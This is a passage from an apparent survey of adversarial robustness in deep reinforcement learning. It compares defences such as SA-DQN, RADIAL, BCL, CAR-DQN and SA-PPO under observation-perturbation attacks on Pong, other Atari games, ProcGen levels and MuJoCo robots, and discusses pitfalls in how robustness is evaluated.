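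Li and colleagues extend these guarantees to an agent's risk of a very bad result. Their measure is (1/β) · log E[exp(β · total reward)], with β below zero, which is roughly the average total reward minus a penalty for its variance. They tested it on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and a problem about when to repair a machine. Training with moderate risk aversion generally raised the certified bound, but excessive risk aversion lowered it. In the repair problem, a risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so a small error in the reading is less likely to change its decision. None of the three tasks is an Atari game, and Li and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs only the first observation.

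These guarantees are hard to compare with the usual Pong results because they define ε differently. In the Pong tests, ε limits the change to each pixel in each frame separately. In Kumar and colleagues' and Li and colleagues' work, it limits the combined length (ℓ2 norm) of all the perturbations in a game. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by 1/255 produces a perturbation of length 0.33, and doing this for 1,000 frames brings the combined length to about 10. To keep t at 0.38 against this attack, σ would also have to be about 10, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, so the agent would see only noise. A useful certificate of this kind therefore cannot cover the standard attack on Pong, even at the smallest usual budget.

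### Why a perfect Pong score says little

Pong's maximum score of 21 is easy to reach. In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests at 3/255, SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN, RADIAL-A3C and an undefended A3C agent all scored exactly 21, so the test could not rank them. Just below the maximum, large differences in how often agents lose rallies change the score only slightly. An agent that wins 95% of its rallies will average about 19.9, while one that wins 99% loses a fifth as many rallies but will average only about 20.8.

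Averages in the middle of the scale can be misleading too. A DQN trained at a single fixed budget averaged 9.9 under attack at 10/255. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, the paper that introduced BCL, reports a standard error of 3.7 over 20 games, so the standard deviation of single games was about 16.5. Since the largest standard deviation possible with an average of 9.9 is 18.5, most of the games must have been heavy wins or heavy losses, not the moderate wins that the average suggests.

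A defence can seem to provide robustness that the undefended agent already had. The undefended A3C agent's score under PGD did not collapse until 5/255, where it fell to −17.85, so a defence tested on A3C only up to 3/255 would appear to work perfectly even if it did nothing. Yet the undefended agent's GWC was −21 even at 1/255. This could mean that PGD missed a serious weakness, or that interval bounds are so loose for an ordinary network that the GWC calculation lets the attacker choose almost any move.

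Attacks on a similar agent make the first explanation more plausible. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) attacked an undefended A2C agent on Pong at ε = 0.0005, about an eighth of a brightness step. One attack left its score at 18, but the two strongest lowered it to −11 and −13. The comparison is not exact, because Oikarinen and colleagues' A3C agent had a different network, whose max-pooling layers may have helped it resist attacks. Still, learning a policy directly is not enough to make a Pong agent robust.

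### Stronger attacks

RADIAL-DQN at 5/255 is the clearest example of a robustness result that depended on the attack. It scored 21 on Pong under Oikarinen and colleagues' ten-step PGD. When *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* tested their released network with 30-step PGD, the score was −17.7.

The size of the steps may matter as well as their number. In Zhang and colleagues' version of the ten-step attack, each step moves a pixel by a tenth of the budget, so a pixel that first moves in the wrong direction may never reach the harmful end of its range. The 30-step attack uses steps of 0.1, more than twice the width of that range at 5/255. Any step can therefore move a pixel from one end to the other, so later steps can correct early mistakes.

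A stronger attack can also reverse the ranking of two defences. On BankHeist at 5/255, RADIAL-DQN scored 1,182.5 under ten-step PGD and SA-DQN scored 1,130. The BCL paper used four attacks and reported the lowest score for each defence, which was 581.5 for RADIAL-DQN and 1,126 for SA-DQN. Both evaluations seem to have used the SA-DQN network that Zhang and colleagues released, since its scores without an attack were 1,237.6 and 1,237.5. Its scores under attack were also nearly the same in both evaluations at 5/255, but its score fell to 63 at 10/255.

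PGD treats each frame separately, whereas the most damaging attacker would plan ahead. In Pong, it might lead the agent to move its paddle to the far end of the screen long before the ball comes back, when the wrong move does not yet affect the score. Sun and colleagues built PA-AD, an attack that learns to plan in this way using two parts, a "director" and an "actor".

1. The director looks at the true state and picks the action it wants the agent to take.
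2. The actor uses the agent's gradient to look for a picture within ε that gives this action the largest possible lead over the others.
3. The agent sees the altered picture and acts.
4. The director receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and learns from it by ordinary reinforcement learning.

PA-AD's director is much easier to train than SA-RL, an earlier learned attack, because it only has to choose one of the agent's actions, while SA-RL has to choose a change for every pixel. The table gives Sun and colleagues' results for an undefended DQN on Pong at ε = 0.0002, about a twentieth of a brightness step.

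| Attack | Aim | Pong score |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | none | 21 |
| SA-RL | learn a harmful change for every pixel | 20 |
| MaxDiff | change the action probabilities as much as possible | 15 |
| MinQ | cause the action with the lowest Q-value | 14 |
| MinBest (FGSM) | make the best action less likely | −10 |
| MinBest with momentum | the same, in ten steps | −14 |
| PA-AD | learn which action to cause in each state | −21 |

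With the same agent and the same budget, scores range across almost the whole scale depending on the attack. SA-RL could in theory find the best attack, but it does hardly better than random noise because it did not learn a good attack in the training time available. Sun and colleagues prove that PA-AD can also find the best attack, but their proof assumes that the director learns perfectly and the actor always finds the best picture. A score under PA-AD is therefore only an upper limit on the agent's score under the best attack.

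Sun and colleagues also tested PA-AD on defended agents in RoadRunner and BankHeist. At a budget of 1/255, it lowered SA-DQN's RoadRunner score from 46,440 to 38,652 and left its BankHeist score of 1,237 unchanged. RADIAL-DQN also did well at that budget. At 3/255, however, its RoadRunner score fell from 39,102 without an attack to 9,808 under MinBest and 1,366 under PA-AD, though it was 39,866 under MinQ. All three attacks used 30-step PGD to alter the images, so the difference came from their objectives. In the same test, PA-AD lowered RADIAL-A3C's score only from 30,854 to 29,768.

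These results show that a defence can withstand several standard attacks and still fail against one that plans, but we can't infer from them how RADIAL-DQN would do against PA-AD on Pong. On Pong at 1/255, SA-DQN's certificate rules out such a failure for the frames it covers, because no attacker can change the agent's moves in those frames.

### When the gradient disappears

More steps do not help PGD against obfuscated gradients. If the gradient is zero at the starting picture, every step leaves it unchanged.

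Suppose the lead of the best action over its rival depends on one pixel, which the attacker can shift by x, anywhere from −0.08 to 0.08:

lead = 1 − max(0, 50 · (x − 0.05))

When x is below 0.05, the lead is exactly 1 and its gradient is zero, so PGD starting from x = 0 never moves. But at x = 0.08 the lead is −0.5, so the agent would choose the wrong action. An attacker who starts from a random point has a 19% chance of landing above 0.05, where following the gradient leads to 0.08.

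Networks trained with RADIAL's penalty have obfuscated gradients, so the BCL paper also tested its DQN agents with attacks that start from random points. Besides 30-step PGD, it used FGSM with one random start and two versions of FGSM that try up to 1,000 random starts per frame. One version stops at the first perturbation that changes the agent's action. The other tries all 1,000 and picks the perturbation that causes the action with the lowest Q-value.

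The Pong network with near-zero gradients would have looked perfectly robust if it had been tested only with PGD, normally a stronger attack than FGSM. It scored 21 under PGD at both 20/255 and 25/255. At 20/255, it scored 12.3 under FGSM with one random start, and −20.9 and −20.7 under the two versions with 1,000 starts. At 25/255, it scored about −21 under all three.

PGD is still needed when FGSM uses random starts. Another Pong network, trained on perturbed pictures at a fixed budget of 20/255, scored 20.6 at that budget under FGSM with one random start, 6.7 under the more damaging version with 1,000 starts, and −20.9 under PGD. A careful test needs both kinds of attack and should take the lowest score as its result.

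Even the worst score from four attacks can overstate robustness. One network trained with a plain RADIAL curriculum scored 11.9 on Freeway at ε = 10/255, 0.2 at 15/255 and 13 at 20/255, each time under the worst of the four. The true worst-case reward cannot rise with ε, because an attacker with a budget of 20/255 can use every perturbation allowed at 15/255. The attacks at 20/255 must therefore have missed more damaging perturbations that were available to them. Testing a range of budgets is an easy way to check for this problem, because a score that rises clearly as the budget grows shows that the attack is too weak.

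### Differences between training runs

The standard errors in these papers come from playing many games with one trained network, so they measure how much its score varies from game to game, but not how much scores vary between training runs. The BCL paper therefore did three independent training runs for most of the methods it trained itself, and reports the median run in its main results. The table gives all three Pong scores at 10/255, under the worst attack on each network.

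| Training method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed pictures, fixed budget of 25/255 | 9.9 | −16.9 | 18.0 |
| Perturbed pictures, plain curriculum | −21.0 | 20.4 | 21.0 |
| RADIAL's penalty, plain curriculum | 21.0 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| RADIAL's penalty, BCL | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Perturbed pictures, BCL without skipping | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Perturbed pictures, BCL with skipping | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |

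In three of the six rows, the same method produced both a nearly perfect agent and one that lost almost every point, so anyone who trained only one network could have reported either result.

The earlier conclusion that BCL's repeated runs at each stage probably matter rested on the medians alone, and the table also weakens it. With RADIAL's penalty, the plain curriculum succeeded in one of three attempts and BCL in two. If the two methods were equally good, BCL would still come out ahead by at least this much half the time by chance. The evidence for BCL with perturbed pictures is much stronger, because all six networks scored at least 20.1 at every budget tested, up to 25/255.

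SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN do not appear in the table because the BCL paper tested only one released network for each. One network is enough to show that a method can produce a robust network, but anyone who wants to use the method in another game has to train a new one and needs to know how often training succeeds.

### What a Pong result must show before its transfer is worth testing

Testers must first compare the defended agent with an undefended one that uses the same algorithm and network. If the undefended agent also scores 21 at the chosen ε, the test cannot show that the defence did anything. Testers should then increase ε until the defended agent fails too, because two agents that both score 21 may fail at very different values of ε. The agent's decisions must also affect its score. They had little effect in CoinRun, a ProcGen game where one fixed action does about as well as a defended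 agent.

Researchers should then test the defence against several attacks, including PGD with many steps, gradient attacks from random starting points and a learned attack that plans ahead. They should report the lowest score, which should not rise as the attack budget grows. At small budgets, a certificate for every frame can replace all these attacks. Finally, the result should hold in several independent training runs, and researchers should report the failures as well as the median.

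SA-DQN meets the standard for attacks on Pong at 1/255 because it has a certificate, but only for one released network. RADIAL-DQN loses its perfect score at 5/255 under a stronger attack, so a failure at 5/255 in another game would not show that the defence had failed to transfer. BCL with perturbed pictures has the best results at large budgets, with six successful runs and four attacks, but none of those attacks plans ahead.

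## Do the same methods work on other video games?

The best defences still protect an agent on other Atari games, but they usually preserve less of its score than on Pong. The defence that works best on Pong is often not the best on other games. Most of the evidence comes from Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner, the three games researchers usually test alongside Pong, and from three ProcGen games.

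### One method on four Atari games

BCL with perturbed pictures and no skipping is a good method to compare across games because it succeeded on Pong in all three training runs. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* reports the lowest score under the same four attacks for separate networks on each of four games.

Raw scores are no use for comparing games, since a perfect Pong score is 21 and a good RoadRunner score is above 40,000. We can instead calculate the share of the score that survives an attack:

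share kept = (score under attack − lowest score) / (score without attack − lowest score)

Under these attacks, an undefended DQN gets the lowest score on each game, which is −21 on Pong and 0 on the other three. On BankHeist, the BCL agent scored 1,285.5 without an attack and 988.5 at ε = 10/255, so it kept 77% of its original score.

| Game | No attack | 10/255 | Share kept | Share kept, all three runs | 15/255 | Share kept |
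|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% | 99.5–100% | not tested | – |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 28.8 | 85% | 79–92% | 21.6 | 64% |
| BankHeist | 1,285.5 | 988.5 | 77% | 54–77% | 250.5 | 19% |
| RoadRunner | 45,815 | 11,405 | 25% | 25–41% | 6,335 | 14% |

Pong has no result at 15/255, but the same network still scored 21.0 at 20/255 and 25/255.

The ranges at 10/255 do not overlap, so the order of the games is probably not due to chance in training, although there were only three runs and Freeway and BankHeist are close. The scores in the table come from the run with the median overall result. At 10/255, that run was the best of the three on BankHeist and the worst on RoadRunner, so the gap between these two games is probably smaller than in the table.

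Part of the order may also come from the rules of the games. A Pong agent that misses a ball loses one point and plays on. In Freeway, a collision pushes the chicken back, so the agent loses time. In BankHeist and RoadRunner, the agent can lose a life through a mistake, and it stops scoring when it has none left. If an attack makes a RoadRunner agent lose lives twice as fast, its score will roughly halve, whereas losing twice as many rallies barely lowers a near-perfect Pong score. The RoadRunner network may therefore be harder to fool than one would guess from its 25%.

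The Freeway shares are probably too high, because an agent can score well above 0 there without looking at the screen. Oikarinen and colleagues trained one Freeway agent with their other version of RADIAL, which puts an upper limit on the ordinary loss. The agent scored 21.75 both without an attack and under every attack, and they could certify all of its actions at 1/255. It had probably learned to keep moving up whatever it saw. If a blind agent scores about 21.75, the BCL agent does no better with its 21.6 at 15/255. Measured from 21.75 instead of 0, the BCL agent's share at 10/255 would fall from 85% to (28.8 − 21.75) / (34.0 − 21.75) = 58%, which would put Freeway below BankHeist.

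### The best defence on Pong is not the best elsewhere

The next table compares the median networks in the BCL paper at 10/255. "Fixed budget" means training on perturbed pictures at a single ε, without a curriculum. The method in the last row starts with RADIAL's penalty and switches to perturbed pictures when the penalty stops working.

| Defence | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
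| SA-DQN | −21.0 | 19.3 | 63.0 | 0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | −21.0 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 495 |
| Fixed budget | 9.9 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| BCL, perturbed pictures, no skipping | 21.0 | 28.8 | 988.5 | 11,405 |
| BCL, perturbed pictures, skipping | 21.0 | 31.1 | 664.0 | 15,785 |
| BCL, RADIAL's penalty | 21.0 | 33.4 | 1,223.5 | 37,865 |
| BCL, penalty then pictures | – | – | 1,010.5 | 37,665 |

Choosing among three versions of BCL by their Pong scores would mean dropping RADIAL's penalty, which helps on RoadRunner. The three tie on Pong at 10/255, but at 25/255 the version with the penalty scores −21, while the two that train on perturbed pictures still score about 21. On RoadRunner at 10/255, all three networks trained with the penalty scored at least 37,865, and none of the six trained only on perturbed pictures scored more than 19,110.

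At 15/255, the combination scored highest on both BankHeist (961.5) and RoadRunner (25,325). The median networks for the other methods scored at most 586.5 on BankHeist and 6,350 on RoadRunner. The combination could not be used on Pong because the network's gradients were near zero. The combination's results are less certain than the others because they come from one network per game.

Training at a fixed budget gave promising results on Pong that did not carry over to Freeway. On Pong, four of the nine networks trained this way had positive scores at 10/255, where SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN both lost every point. On Freeway, eight of the nine scored 0 and the other scored 0.1.

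Pong is not always the easiest game, though. Oikarinen and colleagues tested SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN under ten-step PGD, with all agents trained for 1/255.

| Game | Defence | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.75 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.05 | 27.65 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.35 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
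| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,237.6 | 1,237.0 | 1,213.0 | 1,130.0 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,348 | 1,182.5 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

At 5/255, five times its training budget, SA-DQN kept 92% of its score on Freeway and 91% on BankHeist, but only 3% on Pong and 7% on RoadRunner. Testing only on Pong would therefore miss its robustness on Freeway and BankHeist. SA-DQN's BankHeist result held even under the BCL paper's stronger attacks. RADIAL-DQN's RoadRunner result is less reliable, since those attacks lowered the score from 23,820 to 7,195.

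Two other defences did well on Pong but failed on other games even without an attack. RS-DQN, the older method with a second network, scored 19.73 on Pong without an attack and 18.13 under an attack at 1/255. Without an attack, it scored only 238.66 on BankHeist, where an undefended DQN scored 1,325.5, and 12,106.67 on RoadRunner, where the undefended DQN scored 43,390. Oikarinen and colleagues also trained SA-DQN with plain interval bounds in place of its usual tighter ones. This version still scored 21 on Pong, both without an attack and at 1/255, but it scored 0 on BankHeist even without an attack.

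The natural resistance of undefended A3C agents also transfers poorly to other games. At 3/255, the undefended A3C agent kept its perfect score on Pong, about half its score on BankHeist and less than a tenth on RoadRunner. RADIAL-A3C kept 86% of its score on RoadRunner at the same budget, so the defence clearly had a benefit there that the Pong test could not show.

### Defences from 2025

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, introduced a defence called CAR-DQN and tested it on the same four Atari games. Ordinary DQN training reduces the average error of the Q-values. They argue that a small average can hide large errors on a few pictures, which are the ones an attacker will look for. CAR-DQN instead estimates the error under the worst perturbation of each picture and gives most weight to the largest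 errors:

weight of a move ∝ exp(worst-case error / λ)

With λ = 1, a move with an error of 3 gets about seven times the weight of a move with an error of 1. As λ approaches 0, only the largest error in each batch counts, and when λ is very large, all errors count equally.

The table gives the lower of the scores under two attacks, ten-step PGD and MinBest, both at 5/255. WocaR-DQN is a 2022 defence that trains the agent on an estimate of its worst-case value.

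| Game | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19.6 | 4.9 | 20.6 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| BankHeist | 1,029.8 | 732.6 | 1,041.4 | 1,191.0 |
| RoadRunner | 3,074 | 23,248 | 6,538 | 15,592 |

CAR-DQN is the best of the four on Pong and BankHeist, but RADIAL-DQN beats it on RoadRunner. WocaR-DQN gets a nearly perfect score on Pong but keeps only 15% of its score on RoadRunner. These rankings could change under stronger attacks. For example, RADIAL-DQN scored 4.9 on Pong in this comparison but −17.7 under 30-step PGD in the BCL paper.

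Defences that score the same on Pong can score very differently on another game, even with perturbations of only 1/255. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests, both versions of SA-DQN scored 21 on Pong, but on RoadRunner the version trained with PGD scored 20,482 and the version trained with upper limits scored 44,960.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also prove that the best ordinary policy is the best robust policy too, if no perturbation within ε can turn a picture into one where a different move is best. The three-state example in the first section breaks this condition because its attacker can show any state in place of any other. The condition plausibly holds for Pong when ε is a few brightness steps, since changes that small cannot visibly move the ball. Without an attack, CAR-DQN scored about as well as the undefended DQN, or better, on all four games. A game that depends on faint details might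 not meet the condition, and a robust policy could then again score lower without an attack.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses random noise to certify lower bounds on reward. Its method, CAMP, trains the agent on noisy images and adds a loss that widens the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, so that only a larger perturbation can reverse their ranking. A second network, trained only to play well, keeps the Q-values realistic. On Pong, Freeway and BankHeist, CAMP certified higher rewards than training with noise alone, but the gains were smaller than on two tasks with numerical observations.

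The setting is also easier than usual. CAMP's Pong game lasts for a single rally, and its budget limits the combined length of all perturbations in a game. The clearest gains were at budgets of about 0.04 to 0.25 on Pong, 0.15 to 0.4 on Freeway and 0 to 0.3 on BankHeist. Changing every pixel of one frame by 1/255 uses 0.33, so the results cover attacks whose total size over a whole game is roughly that of the standard attack on one frame.

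### New levels of the same game

Every game of Pong has the same court, paddles and opponent. ProcGen games generate a new layout for each level, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others.

Oikarinen and colleagues trained PPO agents, with and without RADIAL, on 200 levels of each of three games. In FruitBot, a robot moves through gaps in walls, collecting fruit and avoiding other food. In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps to a coin at the end of the level, and in Jumper it searches a cave for a carrot. The networks were larger than the Atari ones, and RADIAL's training budget was again 1/255. Each trained agent played 1,000 episodes on the training levels and 1,000 on levels drawn from the full range, almost all of which were new to it.

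Of the published experiments covered here, this one comes closest to testing whether a trained network stays robust in a new environment. The weights stay fixed while the layout changes, so the network has to be robust on images that were not part of its defensive training. Moving from Pong to another game would be a much harder test, because the rules, actions and rewards would also change.

| Game | Agent | Training levels, no attack | Training levels, 5/255 | Full range, no attack | Full range, 5/255 |
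|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | PPO | 30.20 | 8.79 | 26.09 | 8.51 |
| FruitBot | RADIAL-PPO | 28.03 | 27.50 | 26.08 | 25.81 |
| CoinRun | PPO | 8.31 | 3.32 | 6.65 | 3.36 |
| CoinRun | RADIAL-PPO | 7.12 | 7.34 | 6.66 | 6.67 |
| Jumper | PPO | 8.69 | 3.42 | 4.22 | 3.15 |
| Jumper | RADIAL-PPO | 6.59 | 6.83 | 3.85 | 3.59 |

The best evidence of transfer comes from FruitBot. Under a 5/255 attack, RADIAL-PPO kept 98% of its score on the training levels and 99% on the full range, while the undefended agent kept about a third or less on both. On Jumper, the RADIAL agent scored 2.74 points lower on new levels even without an attack, and the attack lowered its score by only another 0.26. However, its advantage over the undefended agent was small, at 3.59 to 3.15 with a standard error of 0.15 on each.

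These agents always took their most probable action. Oikarinen and colleagues also let them sample actions from their probabilities. On the full range of Jumper levels at 5/255, sampling raised the undefended agent's score from 3.15 to 4.55, a larger gain than RADIAL had given without sampling. RADIAL-PPO also improved, to 5.53, so the defence still helped. On CoinRun, sampling reduced RADIAL's lead from 3.31 points to 1.25.

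The number of training levels matters too. Without an attack, RADIAL-PPO played new FruitBot levels about as well as ordinary PPO, except when both had trained on only ten levels. Pong effectively has one level, so a Pong experiment cannot show whether a defence needs more varied training levels.

### CoinRun and larger perturbations

The BCL paper leaves CoinRun out because a single fixed action earns about as much as RADIAL-PPO at any ε. An agent that always takes the same action ignores the screen, so it looks perfectly robust to any change in the picture. RADIAL-PPO's scores on the full range of levels fit this explanation, at 6.66 without an attack and 6.71, 6.71 and 6.67 at ε = 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255.

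RADIAL-PPO scored 7.12 on the training levels, slightly higher than on the full range, which suggests that it learned something about those levels rather than just a fixed action. But if a blind agent can do as well, the CoinRun result is not evidence that RADIAL works on new games or levels. The undefended agent did no better, scoring 6.65 without an attack, so there was hardly any skill on new CoinRun levels for a defence to protect.

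FruitBot does not have this problem. When the BCL paper attacked the same RADIAL-PPO network with 30-step PGD at 10/255, the network's score on the training levels fell to −0.90. The attack could not have lowered the score of an agent that ignored the screen, so the network's robustness at 5/255 must have come from how it processed the image.

The same test showed that RADIAL can make an agent less robust at budgets well above the one it trained for. On the full range of FruitBot levels at 10/255, RADIAL-PPO scored −1.24 and undefended PPO scored 1.70. On Jumper, RADIAL-PPO was slightly ahead at 10/255 (3.03 to 2.81), but behind at 20/255 (2.04 to 2.62) and further behind at 40/255 (1.44 to 2.50). Pong with a DQN could not have revealed this harm, because the undefended agent already scores −21, the lowest possible score.

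BCL did much better at these budgets. On the full range of FruitBot levels, its median network scored 28.81 without an attack and 21.63 at 20/255. Training at a fixed budget gave similar scores of 28.26 and 20.44, so the curriculum contributed little. The curriculum mattered more on Jumper. At 40/255, the three BCL networks that started from undefended PPO scored between 4.14 and 4.43 on the full range of levels, while three networks trained at a fixed 40/255 scored between 2.51 and 3.39.

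The ProcGen tests used only 30-step PGD, not the random-start attacks that exposed one of the Pong networks. BCL's ProcGen networks were trained on perturbed images rather than with RADIAL's penalty, which makes obfuscated gradients less likely. Only a test with other attacks could rule them out.

### How much retuning each game needed

RADIAL has the best evidence that settings carry over from Pong. Oikarinen and colleagues chose RADIAL-DQN's learning rate, batch size, exploration rate and loss weight κ by what worked best on Pong. They used the same settings for the other three Atari games, except that on RoadRunner the agent ended training with 1% random moves instead of 5%. With these settings, RADIAL-DQN kept nearly all of its score at 1/255 on every game. RADIAL-A3C also needed one change for RoadRunner, a κ of 0.8 instead of 0.9.

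This success depended on RADIAL's margin of half the gap between two Q-values, which was picked for simplicity and never tuned. With a margin of a quarter and no attack, the BankHeist agent still scored 1,347.5, but the RoadRunner agent's score fell from 44,495 to 20,385. With three quarters, the scores fell to 896 and 4,870 respectively. Starting with a quarter could have made RADIAL seem to work on BankHeist but fail on RoadRunner.

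Pong scores can also be a poor guide to which setting will work best in another game. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried three values of CAR-DQN's λ and attacked each network with PGD at 1/255. On Pong, the scores were 21.0 with λ = 0, 21.0 with λ = 1 and 20.7 with an infinite λ. On RoadRunner, they were 24,540, 48,230 and 36,760 respectively. The Pong results give no reason to prefer λ = 1 to λ = 0, although that choice nearly doubles the RoadRunner score.

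BCL needed the most changes, as the BCL paper's settings show.

| Setting | On Pong | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs per stage | up to 3 | up to 5 on BankHeist, 1 on FruitBot and Jumper |
| Learning rate on perturbed pictures | 0.000125 | 0.000000125 on RoadRunner, for the combination with RADIAL's penalty |
| Attack used in training | one-step FGSM from a random start | ten-step PGD on Jumper |
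| Reward under attack needed to skip a stage | 20 | 25 on Freeway, 1,000 on BankHeist, 12,000 on RoadRunner |

The learning rate on RoadRunner had to be a thousand times lower because the usual rate reduced the agent's nominal reward. On Jumper, the one-step attack was too weak. PPO's training was more stable than a DQN's, so it needed only one run per stage, which is one reason to extend BCL to other algorithms.

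To skip a stage, an agent had to play almost perfectly under attack on Pong but needed only 12,000 points on RoadRunner, about a quarter of a good score. Requiring a near-perfect score on RoadRunner too would have ruled out nearly all skipping at larger budgets, so the researchers had to know roughly how robust an agent could become before they could set the threshold.

The best starting point also changed. BCL began with RADIAL networks on Atari, but on Jumper it generally worked better at 20/255 and 40/255 when it started from undefended PPO, because RADIAL had lowered both the agent's nominal reward and its robustness at those budgets. A curriculum based on RADIAL's penalty did not work on Jumper, although the same penalty had given BCL its best RoadRunner results at 10/255.

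## Do the defences carry over to control and driving tasks?

The training defences also protect simulated robots, although researchers had to write new formulas for them. How much they help depends heavily on the task and the learning algorithm. On small tasks, a more cautious rule for choosing actions can protect an agent without retraining. Simple filters carry over worst. Averaging the last few observations helped one agent under attack land a spacecraft, but it nearly halved another agent's score on a driving task.

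### What changes when the agent sees numbers

A Pong agent receives 28,224 brightness values, all on the same scale. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, it receives four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. These have different units, so the same ε can be a much larger change for one than for another. Venkatesh and colleagues used ε = 0.05 for each. For the position, this is about 2% of the distance the cart can move from the centre before the game ends. For the angle, it is 0.05 radians, or 2.9 degrees, which is about 24% of the 12-degree lean that ends the game. Rescaling the inputs, as in the MuJoCo tests, makes them similar in size, but some still matter more to the task than others.

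The attacker also has fewer inputs to change. By Goodfellow and colleagues' argument from the first section, changing a Pong stack by ε = 1/255 gives a shift of about 111 times the average weight. Hopper has 11 inputs, so even ε = 0.075 gives a shift of only 0.8 times the average weight. Tiny changes cannot add up to much across 11 inputs, so the attacker has to change each one more.

Larger changes can alter what the observation means. A slight change in brightness leaves the ball in the same place in a Pong picture, but a pole angle that is wrong by 2.9 degrees looks exactly like a true reading from another situation, where a different push may be best. Li, Zhang and colleagues' proof that the best ordinary policy is also the best robust one does not cover such cases, so a robust agent may have to give up some nominal reward. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*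 (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The short bridge is better on a clear day, but the wide one may be better in fog, in which case training the agent to keep its clear-day choice would be the wrong defence.

Continuous actions require a different loss as well. RADIAL's better loss keeps the output for the best action away from the outputs for other actions, so it needs a separate output for each action. A network that controls the forces on a robot's joints instead outputs the centre and width of a bell curve, from which the agent draws its action. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used their other version of RADIAL, which limits how large the ordinary loss can become under attack.

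For example, suppose the agent applied a force of 0.7, and an attacker could have moved the centre of the curve to anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If the force worked better than expected, RADIAL-PPO calculates the loss as if the centre were 0.4, where a force of 0.7 is least likely. If it worked worse than expected, RADIAL-PPO uses 0.6, where that force is most likely. Training then makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, even in these worst cases. SA-PPO, the version of Zhang and colleagues' defence for continuous actions, instead penalises how much a perturbation can change the whole curve.

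### SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO on simulated robots

Oikarinen and colleagues compared both defences with ordinary PPO on three MuJoCo robots: the two-legged Walker2D, the one-legged Hopper, and HalfCheetah, a flat running animal. They trained every agent for about 4.1 million steps and tested it for 50 episodes at each attack budget. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the observation that changes the agent's action the most.

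| Robot | Agent | No attack | 0.0375 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | PPO | 3,635 | 1,969 | 1,283 | 670 |
| Walker2D | SA-PPO | 3,776 | 3,924 | 3,264 | 3,652 |
| Walker2D | RADIAL-PPO | 5,252 | 5,108 | 4,475 | 3,895 |
| Hopper | PPO | 2,741 | 2,034 | 1,524 | 970 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,585 | 3,365 | 3,165 | 2,248 |
| Hopper | RADIAL-PPO | 3,738 | 3,685 | 3,252 | 2,499 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 5,566 | 5,518 | 5,179 | 1,484 |
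| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 4,175 | 4,169 | 4,179 | 4,173 |
| HalfCheetah | RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 | 4,630 | 4,480 | 4,009 |

Both defences help on Walker2D and Hopper. At 0.15, the undefended agent kept 18% of its score on Walker2D and 35% on Hopper, while the defended agents kept at least 63% on both.

On HalfCheetah, the undefended agent outscored both defended agents up to ε = 0.075, and Oikarinen and colleagues describe the environment as naturally robust up to that budget. But at ε = 0.15, the undefended agent's score fell to about a third of the defended agents' scores. The undefended A3C agent on Pong also held up at small budgets and then collapsed. In both cases, testing only at small budgets would make a defence look useless or even harmful.

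RADIAL-PPO has the highest scores on Walker2D partly because it scores higher without an attack. Under an attack of size 0.15, it kept 74% of its score, compared with 97% for SA-PPO. Its remaining lead of 243 points is only about one standard error, so it is hard to choose between them on this evidence.

MAD only makes the agent act differently, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested an attack that uses a learned model of the robot to predict its next three steps. The attack picks the perturbation that pushes the robot furthest from its predicted path. At a perturbation size of 0.075, RADIAL-PPO scored 4,350 on Walker2D, 3,439 on Hopper and 4,383 on HalfCheetah, about the same as under MAD. But this attack is also designed to change the robot's path rather than lower its score, and three steps is a very short planning horizon.

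RADIAL used a loss weight of κ = 0.5 for all three robots but 0.8 for its Atari DQNs, so Pong's setting did not carry over. The training budget differed between robots: 0.075 on Walker2D and Hopper, and 0.15 on HalfCheetah.

### Trained attackers and larger observations

Nakanishi and colleagues ran a much harder test on the same three robots and on Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 inputs. They used eight attacks on each agent, four of them by trained attackers, and reported the agent's lowest score. They tested both PPO and SAC. SAC needs fewer steps in the environment because it reuses stored experience.

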